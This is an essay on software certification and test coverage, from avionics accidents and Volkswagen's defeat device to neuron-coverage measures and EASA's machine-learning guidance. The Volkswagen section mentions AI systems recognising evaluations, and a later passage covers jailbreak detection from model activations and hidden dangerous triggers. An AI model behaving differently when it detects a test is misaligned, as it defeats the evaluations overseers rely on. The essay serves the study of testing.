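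Airbus had used peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests, and none of them revealed the problem. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on aircraft of this family. It classed the outcome as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and the certification requirements allowed hazardous failures at a rate that low.

Both systems were developed before DO-178B or at about the same time, so neither flight is a clean test of its rules. The 777 unit's developers followed DO-178A while anticipating some of the coming changes, and Airbus developed its flight control system in 1991 and 1992.

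### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, a more recent design, had larger engines that tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, so Boeing added a function called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If the reading stayed high after the pilots had corrected the trim, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few commands. All 189 people aboard died. Another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

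*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines Boeing's safety work on MCAS. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise it and respond. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate anything that could cause the activation. The pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and the alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that a false sensor reading also produced. The accident crews faced all of these and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

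The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the documents sent to the FAA. It also found that Boeing did not consistently update its hazard assessments as MCAS's design changed.

In *Correctness by Construction*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Daniels (2020) saw no evidence that the MCAS software had failed to satisfy its requirements. He thought the engineers had considered a single activation but not a series that could eventually drive the tail to its limit. The FAA (2021) put MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first in its list of safety issues with the aircraft.

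Software whose failure is classified as "major" needs only Level C, but even MC/DC at Level A would have relied on tests derived from the same requirements. If the program is required to activate again after five seconds, a test for that behavior will pass.

One detail of the Lion Air accident does not fit the pattern. Indonesian investigators also criticised Boeing for not detecting a software error that left a warning light inoperative, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The light would have warned the crew that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had acknowledged earlier that year that the display software did not meet its requirements, because it activated the warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator. This error resembles the thrust reverser's test_mode, so coverage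 analysis would probably have had its best chance of helping here, out of everything in the MAX record.

### Other explanations for a good record

Daniels (2020) maintained, even after the MAX accidents, that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software implemented its requirements incorrectly. This could mean that checks on the code work well, but it doesn't show whether coverage analysis contributes. If coverage analysis helps remove coding faults before delivery, most of the faults left to cause accidents will be in the requirements. The record would look the same if reviews and ordinary tests had caught the dangerous coding faults without coverage analysis.

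Nobody can compare airliners whose developers measured coverage with otherwise similar ones whose developers did not. Rushby listed several other possible reasons for the good record: the industry learns from investigations of every accident; airliners are similar to one another and change slowly; and few companies build their systems, most of them with long experience and a strong safety culture. Pilots also catch failures, as the captain did on Malaysia 124, and Daniels worried that the industry had relied less on automation than it supposed.

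Aircraft software also goes through a great deal of testing as part of complete systems, for which developers take no credit under DO-178B. Rushby estimated how much this might matter with the inequality

P(software fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, given that it is imperfect).

Here "imperfect" means the software would eventually cause a safety failure if it ran long enough. From the known incidents, Rushby guessed that recent software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He thought system testing might keep the second probability on the right below 1 in 1,000. In that case, software developed to DO-178B Level A may still have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, which is much less impressive than the one in a billion people might infer from the absence of crashes. Rushby admitted to cutting corners in this calculation, which ignores, among other things, the difference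 between failures per hour and failures per demand.

There is also a little direct evidence comparing software levels. Daniels cites Andy German's static analysis, which examines code without running it, of avionics software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of Level A and Level B software. MC/DC is one of the few requirements that separate the two levels, so this is some evidence against its usefulness. However, many anomalies would never cause a failure, and static analysis can miss errors that do.

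Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A, counting the defects found at each stage. Rushby and colleagues doubt that anyone can evaluate such standards by counting faults in finished safety-critical software, because developers are supposed to have removed nearly all the faults before the final checks.

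Coverage may also improve requirements indirectly. Rushby points out that if tests must come from the requirements and still exercise all the branches in the code, the requirements have to be almost as detailed as the code. Writing requirements in that detail forces engineers to think about cases they might otherwise leave to the programmer. But a detailed requirement can still be wrong, like the MCAS rule about activating again after five seconds.

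### The car that recognised its test

The engineers in these cases made mistakes in good faith. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, ran software designed to pass an emissions test and then behave differently on the road.

Regulators measured a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a set pattern of speeds with the car's wheels turning on rollers. One American test lasted about 31 minutes and covered 11 miles. The pattern was public so that independent laboratories could repeat the test. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that Volkswagen's software recognised the test from measurements such as time and distance travelled. If the car did not seem to be under test, the software disabled some of its emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

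Repeating the laboratory test on any number of cars would not have exposed this. The statistical bound from a run of passed tests did not apply, because the software made the tests unrepresentative of real use. Researchers have seen some AI systems recognise evaluations too.

The first strong evidence of Volkswagen's software came from emissions tests on the road. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them in California. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. American regulators questioned Volkswagen for over a year, and the company admitted to the software in September 2015, while they were refusing to approve its 2016 models. On-road testing is still behavioural testing, since it doesn't require examining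 the engine's software. It succeeded because Volkswagen had not programmed the cars to detect it.

Contag and colleagues later examined the software itself, using the binary code and technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared online. They then wrote a tool to search other versions for the same mechanism. Among 926 software images covering eight years, they identified 406 potential defeat devices, the legal term for such mechanisms. They also found a different defeat device, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X. Road tests of so many old versions would have been impractical and would not have revealed what triggered the change in behaviour.

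Their findings also show why reading only the code may not be enough. Bosch wrote the software for the engine computers, and the carmakers adapted it to each model by setting constants. Two cars could therefore run the same code and behave differently because only one carmaker had enabled the defeat device. An inspector would need to check the constants as well as the code.

Testing from outside can also be improved. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious emission controls by testing vehicles, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz cars. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed the Volkswagen software, told UC San Diego that laboratory testing on rollers was "just not enough anymore".

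Road tests can show that a car pollutes more outside the laboratory, but not whether this is legal. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. According to the University of Michigan, about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Many carmakers acknowledged reducing their emission controls but claimed an exemption applied, for example to protect the engine. To judge such a claim, a regulator needs to know when and why the software reduces the controls.

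American rules already required manufacturers to disclose this. An applicant must give the Environmental Protection Agency a list of every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part of the design that senses conditions and adjusts the emission controls in response. The list must include the conditions each device senses and a justification for each one. The ICCT (March 2016) noted that European law banned defeat devices with effectively the same exemptions as American law, but differed in how manufacturers obtained an exemption and in the penalties for not disclosing such devices.

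The European Union changed its rules the following month. Manufacturers must now give the approval authority a confidential description of their normal and auxiliary emission strategies, including the parameters that each auxiliary strategy changes and the conditions under which it operates. New models have also had to pass an emissions test on the road since 2017. Market surveillance authorities can demand access to software and algorithms under a regulation that has applied since 2020. Volkswagen had broken the American disclosure rule for years without being caught, so regulators also need a way to check what manufacturers disclose.

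### Safety and security standards outside aviation

Safety standards in other industries also recommend structural coverage. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades risks from ASIL A to ASIL D (the most demanding). IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the most demanding). The table compares their recommendations with DO-178C's requirements. The ISO 26262 entries are for tests of individual software units.

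| Measure | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Highly recommended at ASIL A and B, recommended at C and D | Recommended at SIL 1, highly recommended at SIL 2 to 4 | Required at Levels A to C |
| Branch or decision coverage | Recommended at ASIL A, highly recommended at B to D | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Required at Levels A and B |
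| MC/DC | Recommended at ASIL A to C, highly recommended at D | Recommended at SIL 1 to 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 | Required at Level A |

A carmaker can depart from a recommendation if it justifies doing so. The agreement between the standards is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, and neither committee had better experimental data than the aviation industry did.

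Nuclear engineers rely more on statistical testing than aviation engineers do, and Rushby uses his inequality to contrast the two industries. Engineers who assess nuclear protection software assume that it is imperfect and run extensive random tests, typically to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The target can be this modest because other safety systems back up the software. Aviation certification proceeds as if any imperfect software will fail, so it depends entirely on showing that developers have removed the faults.

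Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, however, expects more than the test results. The case for important safety software must have two parts. The first, production excellence, covers how well the supplier specified, built and checked the system. For the second, independent confidence-building measures, people outside the supplier's team examine the finished product. For the most demanding claims, they may analyse the code and run statistical tests. Rushby's talk *Explaining Software Certification* lists nuclear power and trains, alongside passenger aircraft, as areas where certification seems to have worked, so a good record does not depend on following aviation's rules exactly.

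Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels. At the lowest, called "functionally tested", evaluators can work from the product's interfaces and user guidance without the developer's help. At the second, called "structurally tested", the developer must supply design information. Evaluators receive the source code from the fourth level up, and the seventh requires formal verification of the design. No level sets a percentage of code that tests must execute. Instead, developers show how their tests correspond to the interfaces and the design. Evaluators also attempt increasingly difficult attacks, because an attacker can seek out rare inputs.

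### Medicines and pilots

All of these regimes examine structure when the stakes are high enough, but other respected regimes do not require it. American regulators can approve a medicine if adequate and well-controlled studies show that it works and its benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer doesn't have to explain how it works. Doctors have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for decades, and its American label still describes the mechanism as unknown.

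Regulators can accept this partly because trials closely resemble the intended use. Researchers give the drug to people with the condition it is meant to treat and compare them with similar people who did not receive it. The drug cannot recognise that it is in a trial. Patients also share most of their biology, so results from one group are a reasonable guide to results in another. Where the biology differs in important ways, as in children, pregnant women or people with failing kidneys, regulators may require separate studies or add warnings.

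Trials still miss rare harms. An international guideline suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken a drug before it is approved for long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect up to 1 patient in 500, by the 3/n rule. Monitoring therefore continues after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

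Drug regulators also know a good deal about what they approve. The manufacturer must identify the molecule, show that each batch is pure and control how the factory makes it. The trial evidence applies to that molecule, so a company could not keep the approval if it switched to a different one that had done equally well in a few of the same tests.

Pilots are a closer comparison, because they respond to situations and can behave differently when someone is watching. Examiners test how they fly and don't need to know how their brains produce a good landing. Pilots qualify through written examinations, flight tests and experience, which for an American airline pilot generally means at least 1,500 flight hours. European airline pilots repeat a proficiency check every six months.

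But examiners know a great deal about people. Someone who can land in a crosswind at one airport can usually do it at another, and the industry has learned from more than a century of flying how people become tired, distracted or overconfident. Pilots also have medical examinations and normally share the cockpit with a colleague. Even so, a skills test reveals little about what a person may be hiding. In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer who had concealed his mental illness from his employer deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. European rules now require airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying passengers for them.

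For both medicines and pilots, the same test result justifies similar confidence in different cases because the cases are similar inside. An examiner could give a machine the same marks as a human pilot on a flight test, but would have much less reason to expect the machine to cope with an emergency that the test did not include.

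## Experiments with coverage measures for neural networks

Neural networks run on ordinary code, so a developer could measure statement coverage or even MC/DC on that code. The score would usually be close to perfect, but the developer would learn almost nothing about the network from it.

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies an activation function. A common one replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals alone. Nobody types in the weights. Engineers train the network, which means that a program adjusts the weights little by little until the answers on a large collection of examples are good enough. The code that runs the trained network can be as short as this:

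`for layer in layers: x = max(0, layer.weights * x + layer.constants)`

Every input passes through that line, whether the network reads handwritten digits or steers a car. A programmer who wrote the "max" as an explicit "if" would add one decision with one condition. With thousands of neurons, almost any input would make that condition true for some and false for others, so a single photograph could achieve MC/DC. It could do so even on a useless network with random weights, because training changes the weights, not the code. The lookup table of thrust limits had the same problem with only 200 numbers, while a network may have billions.

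Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured code coverage on 15 neural networks, for tasks ranging from recognising digits to detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code for each network, and for most networks one input was enough.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a chosen threshold t:

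neuron coverage = (neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one test x) / (all neurons)

(The formula in the paper has "for all" tests, but the text makes clear that one test is enough.) The ten inputs look much less thorough by this measure. With each layer's outputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.75, they covered 0.3 to 33.1 percent of the neurons, depending on the network.

The faulty thrust reverser is small enough to rebuild as a network and work through by hand. Let L, G and M stand for the lever, on_ground and test_mode, each 1 if true and 0 if false. One possible network has two neurons between its inputs and its output:

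A = max(0, L + G − 1)

B = max(0, L + M − 1)

It deploys the reverser if A + B is more than 0.5. Another network has only one such neuron, and deploys if C is more than 0.5:

C = max(0, 2L + G + M − 2)

Both networks behave exactly like the faulty code in all eight cases. The table leaves out the two cases with test mode on and the lever off, in which every neuron is at zero and the reverser correctly stays stowed.

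| Case | L | G | M | Required | Both networks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | deploy | deploy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | stay stowed | stay stowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | stay stowed | stay stowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stay stowed | stay stowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untested | 1 | 1 | 1 | deploy | deploy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Untested | 1 | 0 | 1 | stay stowed | **deploy** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

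With the threshold at 0, the four original tests activate A but not B, so they cover 50 percent of the first network. They cover 100 percent of the second because Test 1 activates C, so the coverage figure gives no warning there. The gap in the first network is a useful warning, but a tester could close it by adding a test in which everything is true, and that test passes.

Raising the threshold to 1.5 makes the problem worse. No input can cover A or B, so the first network's coverage stays at zero. The second network's coverage also drops to zero, and the only test that restores it is the one with every input true, where the network's output is correct. When the reverser opens in the air, C has the same value as in Test 1.

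The threshold matters just as much on real networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured neuron coverage in eight networks on ordinary images. Average coverage was 85.6 percent with the threshold at 0, 22.8 percent at 0.2, 4.8 percent at 0.5 and 1.2 percent at 0.75. Neither the networks nor the task determines which figure is right.

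### Finer measures

Researchers soon proposed stricter measures, as they had for code. *DeepGauge* (2018) starts by recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. It then divides that range into k equal sections and checks which of them the tests reach, or whether the tests push the neuron outside its range altogether. For a network with N neurons, the main formulas are:

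| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | sections reached, over all neurons / (k × N) |
| Neuron boundary coverage | (neurons driven above their range + neurons driven below it) / (2 × N) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | neurons driven above their range / N |
| Top-k neuron coverage | neurons among the k most active in their layer on at least one test / N |

Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC. They treat a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. In the basic version, sign-sign coverage, the tester needs two inputs, x₁ and x₂, for each pair of neurons a and b such that:

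- a is active on one input and inactive on the other;
- every other neuron in a's layer keeps the same state on both inputs;
- b is active on one input and inactive on the other.

Three variants replace one or both changes of state with a large enough change in value. Sun, Huang and Kroening prove that sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage. In the first reverser network, showing that B affects the output on its own requires testing the case where the reverser opens in the air. In the second network, Tests 1 and 2 already show that C affects the output. Covering every pair takes a lot of work, since two layers of 1,000 neurons form a million pairs.

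Surprise adequacy compares tests with the training data instead of counting parts of the network. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that a good test should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". They record the activations that an input produces, then work out how unusual these are. One version estimates how densely the training examples cluster around those activations, and another measures the distance to the training examples' activations. To turn this into coverage, a tester divides the range of surprise into equal bins:

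surprise coverage = (bins that at least one test falls into) / (all bins)

### Whether coverage finds errors

The first evidence came from DeepXplore itself, which is a program for generating tests as well as the source of the measure. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until one of them disagrees with the others, so nobody has to supply the right answer. In one case, slightly darkening a photograph of a road made a steering network turn towards the guardrail. At each step the program changes the input to increase

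(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has activated).

Setting λ₂ to zero removes only the coverage goal. Pei and colleagues compared the search with and without this goal three times, using 2,000 handwritten digits each time. With the goal, the search found 10 to 14 percent fewer disagreements, but the altered images differed 7 to 30 percent more from the originals. They count this as a success because many small alterations of one image may all exploit the same weakness. That is a fair reason not to rely on the number of errors alone, but a larger change in the pixels doesn't show that the network has failed for a new reason.

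Full coverage was also suspiciously easy to reach. DeepXplore needed 35 starting photographs and about 44 seconds to activate every neuron it counted in VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. At least 965 of those categories had no starting photograph. The count excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

The evidence for DeepGauge was that coverage rose when researchers added adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, gave another explanation for the rise. Adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space that these measures define, while natural inputs are sparse. A search designed to fool the network will therefore find errors almost anywhere it looks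 and raise coverage in the process. In early experiments with natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network got wrong.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) claims to have falsified that result. But it measures which combinations of values appear in the data, and treats this as equivalent to looking at the network's input layer. Even if the rebuttal works, it supports a kind of coverage that testers can measure without looking inside the network.

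In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong and colleagues examined whether coverage indicates how well a network withstands attack. According to the summary in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), networks with high coverage were not necessarily robust, and networks whose coverage rose after retraining were not necessarily more robust than before. The coverage measures correlated with one another, which suggests that a tester gains less from using several than one might hope.

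Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a larger experiment. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack algorithms. To raise neuron coverage, they added a term that pushes activity within a layer to be more even, and varied its strength. This produced 2,095 test sets. For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network.

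Of the 64 results, two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive results came from the same network and attack, for which the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64 results.

Part of this follows from the design, since an algorithm with a second goal will usually do worse at its first. On average, the attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time without the coverage term and 35 percent with the term at full strength. The experiment also counts every fooled image as a separate defect, which *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calls highly misleading because many wrong answers can share one cause. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they do not call it useless. The results support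 that warning, much as the model checker's minimal tests supported the same warning about MC/DC. Whether coverage can find gaps in tests that people chose for other reasons is a separate question. The early results of Li and colleagues are more relevant to it and are also discouraging.

### Recent measures and language models

Newer measures try to avoid thresholds. The best known is neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, meaning how strongly their outputs vary together across the tests. For a layer with m neurons,

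NLC = (sum of the absolute covariances over all pairs) / m²,

where each neuron also pairs with itself, and the network's score is the sum over its layers.

Jinhan Kim, who had helped to devise surprise adequacy, is among the critics. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 62.5 if the two smaller values come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments, the order alone lowered coverage by up to 10.42 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop, although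 that use was one of the attractions of coverage for avionics.

The fullest evidence for language models comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026), which applied seven coverage measures to models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The researchers started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added two kinds of altered copies. Harmless alterations, such as "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer unchanged, while harmful ones, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made it wrong. A measure that responds to errors should rise much more when the harmful copies are added.

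The table shows how many percentage points coverage rose, first for harmless copies and then for harmful ones. The columns are the three main designs of language model, such as Llama-2, BERT and T5, respectively.

| Measure | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
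| Neuron boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |

In the top left cell, harmful copies raised coverage about twice as much as harmless ones. In nearly all the other cells, the two figures almost match. Ren and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.32 percent and conclude that coverage rises mainly because the inputs are new. Many of the other differences are statistically reliable but too small to help a tester find errors.

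The measures did better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, coverage correctly ranked a varied test set above sets of near-copies of a few inputs. In 30 of 33, it ranked a set with two categories above sets with one. Kim and colleagues had objected to this kind of comparison, arguing that diversity and coverage are different things and that neither should be used as the correct answer for the other. A tester who wants variety could also compare the inputs directly, without access to the model.

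These models were small by current standards. The largest in the main results, Llama-2, had 7 billion weights. Ren and colleagues had tuned the models for narrow tasks such as sorting news stories. They left out sign-sign coverage because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of neurons and the square of the number of tests.

### No requirement to trace to

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) predicted that structural measures would be more likely than others to enter certification, because they resemble the established ones for software. The resemblance ends when someone has to explain a gap in coverage. An avionics engineer can usually work out why a line of code did not run, because a programmer wrote it for a reason and the developer's records connect it to a requirement.

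An inactive neuron has its particular weights because they reduced errors on the training examples, and no requirement mentions the neuron. Pei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular task. The engineer therefore has no way to decide whether to add a test, add a requirement or remove the neuron.

Removal is risky as well. If a neuron's output was zero in every test, deleting it leaves every test result the same, so the tests can't show whether the deletion did any harm. In the first reverser network, deleting B would remove exactly the unwanted behaviour, but an engineer knows this only because B has a simple formula with test mode in it. In the second network, C handles both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, so there is no separate neuron to delete. Full access to the weights does not solve this problem, because the engineer still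 lacks a requirement that explains what each part is for.

High coverage is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nobody can compare a single neuron's behaviour with a requirement, as aviation certification demands for code. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that high neuron coverage may only mean that the tests share the biases of the training data. Suppose engineers trained a driving network entirely on daytime photographs. Testing it on more daytime photographs could activate every neuron, but the coverage figure would not show that the network had never been trained on headlights in the dark.

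Some researchers now measure coverage over features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can often describe what such a feature responds to. *Less is Enough* (2026) identifies the features relevant to a task and defines coverage as the share of them that a dataset activates. Testers can compare the feature descriptions with requirements. If no test activates a feature for drug doses, for example, they can ask whether the system is supposed to discuss them.

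This is still far from a test of adequacy. *Less is Enough* uses the measure to create varied data. Its proof that the measure is exact holds by definition, so the proof does not show that the dictionary is complete. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a concept that is absent or extremely rare in the activations used to build the dictionary cannot be recovered as reliably as a common one. The dictionary could therefore lack an entry for a rare trigger of dangerous behaviour, and tests could cover every entry without including that trigger.

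### Choosing tests and spotting unfamiliar inputs

Defenders of these measures argue more modestly that activations can help people choose inputs worth testing. Kim, Feldt and Yoo report that retraining networks on inputs selected by surprise improved their accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5 percent. This is a practical gain and shows that the selected inputs were good training material, but it doesn't show that a test set with high surprise coverage is adequate. For language models, the gain from guidance is smaller. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide test generation, the number of tests that fooled the model rose by 4.56 percent according to their abstract, or 3.35 percent according to their introduction. Measuring activations on a large model takes enough computation that a tester might do better to run more tests instead.

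The measures can also help detect unusual inputs while a system is in use. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) used activations to tell normal requests from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and classified 93.61 percent correctly. This is the best result for defenders of the measures, and it fits the finding by Ren and colleagues that coverage responds to novelty. Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of request, it will raise about 68 false alarms for every attack it catches. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick second check, but not if it blocks the user.

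Such a detector also misses dangerous inputs that produce familiar activations. In the second reverser network, C is 1 both when the reverser opens in the air and when it opens correctly on the runway, so somebody monitoring that neuron would see nothing unusual.

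## How aviation regulators treat machine learning

Processing a single photograph can execute every line of a neural network's code, so coverage of that code gives an aviation authority no information about the network. EASA and the FAA have both asked how the developer chose the data and trained the network, rather than relying on test results alone. Both have started with functions whose failure would do limited harm. They disagree about how much weight to give the developer's process relative to measurements of the finished network.

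Both accept that the existing rules leave a gap. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, traces this view to two industry reports from 2020 and 2021, which concluded that traditional methods could not give enough confidence on their own. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write from the point of view of companies that need approvals.

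### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but companies can already use it when preparing an application. Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned and systematic work to show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that people have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs it has not seen (generalisation) and withstand disturbances (robustness). EASA describes this as opening the "AI black box" as much as practicable.

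Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws machine learning development as a W, which is two Vs in a row. The first V runs from the data requirements down to training and back up to tests of the trained network. The second covers turning that network into software for the aircraft's computer and testing it there.

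The developer of a network that marks the runway for the pilot in images from a nose camera would begin by describing the conditions in which it has to work. EASA calls this description the operational domain for the whole system, and the operational design domain for the learned component. It lists parameters, such as distance, daylight and rain, and their ranges. For the component, the developer may add properties of the camera images, such as contrast or blur from vibration. The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if the aircraft may land in fog but the network is meant only for clear weather.

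The next requirements concern the data. The developer must be able to say where each picture came from, who labelled it and how, how it was processed, and whether the collection represents the whole domain. EASA warns about data from a single source and about differences between the camera used in development and the one used in flight. The developer divides the data into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, the test set may not share any examples with the other two.

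Before training, the developer records the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the method for setting the initial weights and the expected performance. Afterwards, the developer keeps the training curves and provides evidence that the training is reproducible. The developer must also document later changes to the network, such as pruning connections. The network is not allowed to keep learning in service.

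Verification starts with the test set and with tests derived from the requirements. The developer also checks that training is stable, so that replacing some of the examples or starting from different random weights still produces a similar network. The trained network should be stable too, so that a little sensor noise does not change its answer. The developer then tests robustness with snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs. If the results lead the developer to improve the data or the training, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and the developer may have to collect a new one.

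In the second V, programmers turn the network into code under the ordinary software guidance, which still requires statement coverage at Level C. The developer then repeats the evaluation with the test data and explains any difference from the earlier results.

### The generalisation bound

One of EASA's objectives asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap G is the difference between a network's error rate on the training data and its error rate in operation. A bound states that G is below some tolerance ε with probability of at least 1 − δ. EASA gives a classical example:

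G < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of possible models is. The bound gets tighter with more training data and looser if the family is more flexible.

Suppose d is 1 million, which is not large for a neural network, and the developer has a million training pictures. At 99 percent confidence, the formula allows a gap of about 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Lowering that limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of data.

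In the meantime, it accepts another kind of bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. The developer measures the error rate on a large, separate test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 23,000 independent pictures are enough to be 99 percent confident that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one.

This is also testing from outside, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the bound from a run of clean tests. An error rate within one percentage point also falls far short of what aviation expects of its most critical functions. But EASA does not let the developer rely on that number alone. The work on the domain and the data is meant to show that the test pictures resemble those the camera will take in service.

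### What replaces the search for unintended function

After these steps, the developer checks the verification itself. EASA writes that this check supports "the confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour" in the model and the component that contains it. The DO-178B committee gave a very similar purpose for structural coverage analysis.

At this point, EASA instead asks the developer to show that verification covers all the requirements, that the stability checks cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), and that the performance evaluation covers "all pairs of ODD parameters". EASA does not list coverage of code or neurons here.

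Covering every pair of ranges takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. If the runway network's domain has ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 9,765,625 combinations but only 1,125 pairs. A few dozen well-chosen pictures could include every pair, but they might still miss a fault that appears only when rain, low sun and a worn runway marking occur together.

Anyone with the test pictures and the list of parameters could measure this coverage without examining the network's internals, which is a point in favour of outside testing. But it can reveal gaps only along parameters that somebody thought to list. It could not have revealed the altitude warning's forgotten maintenance routine, which a record of executed code could have exposed.

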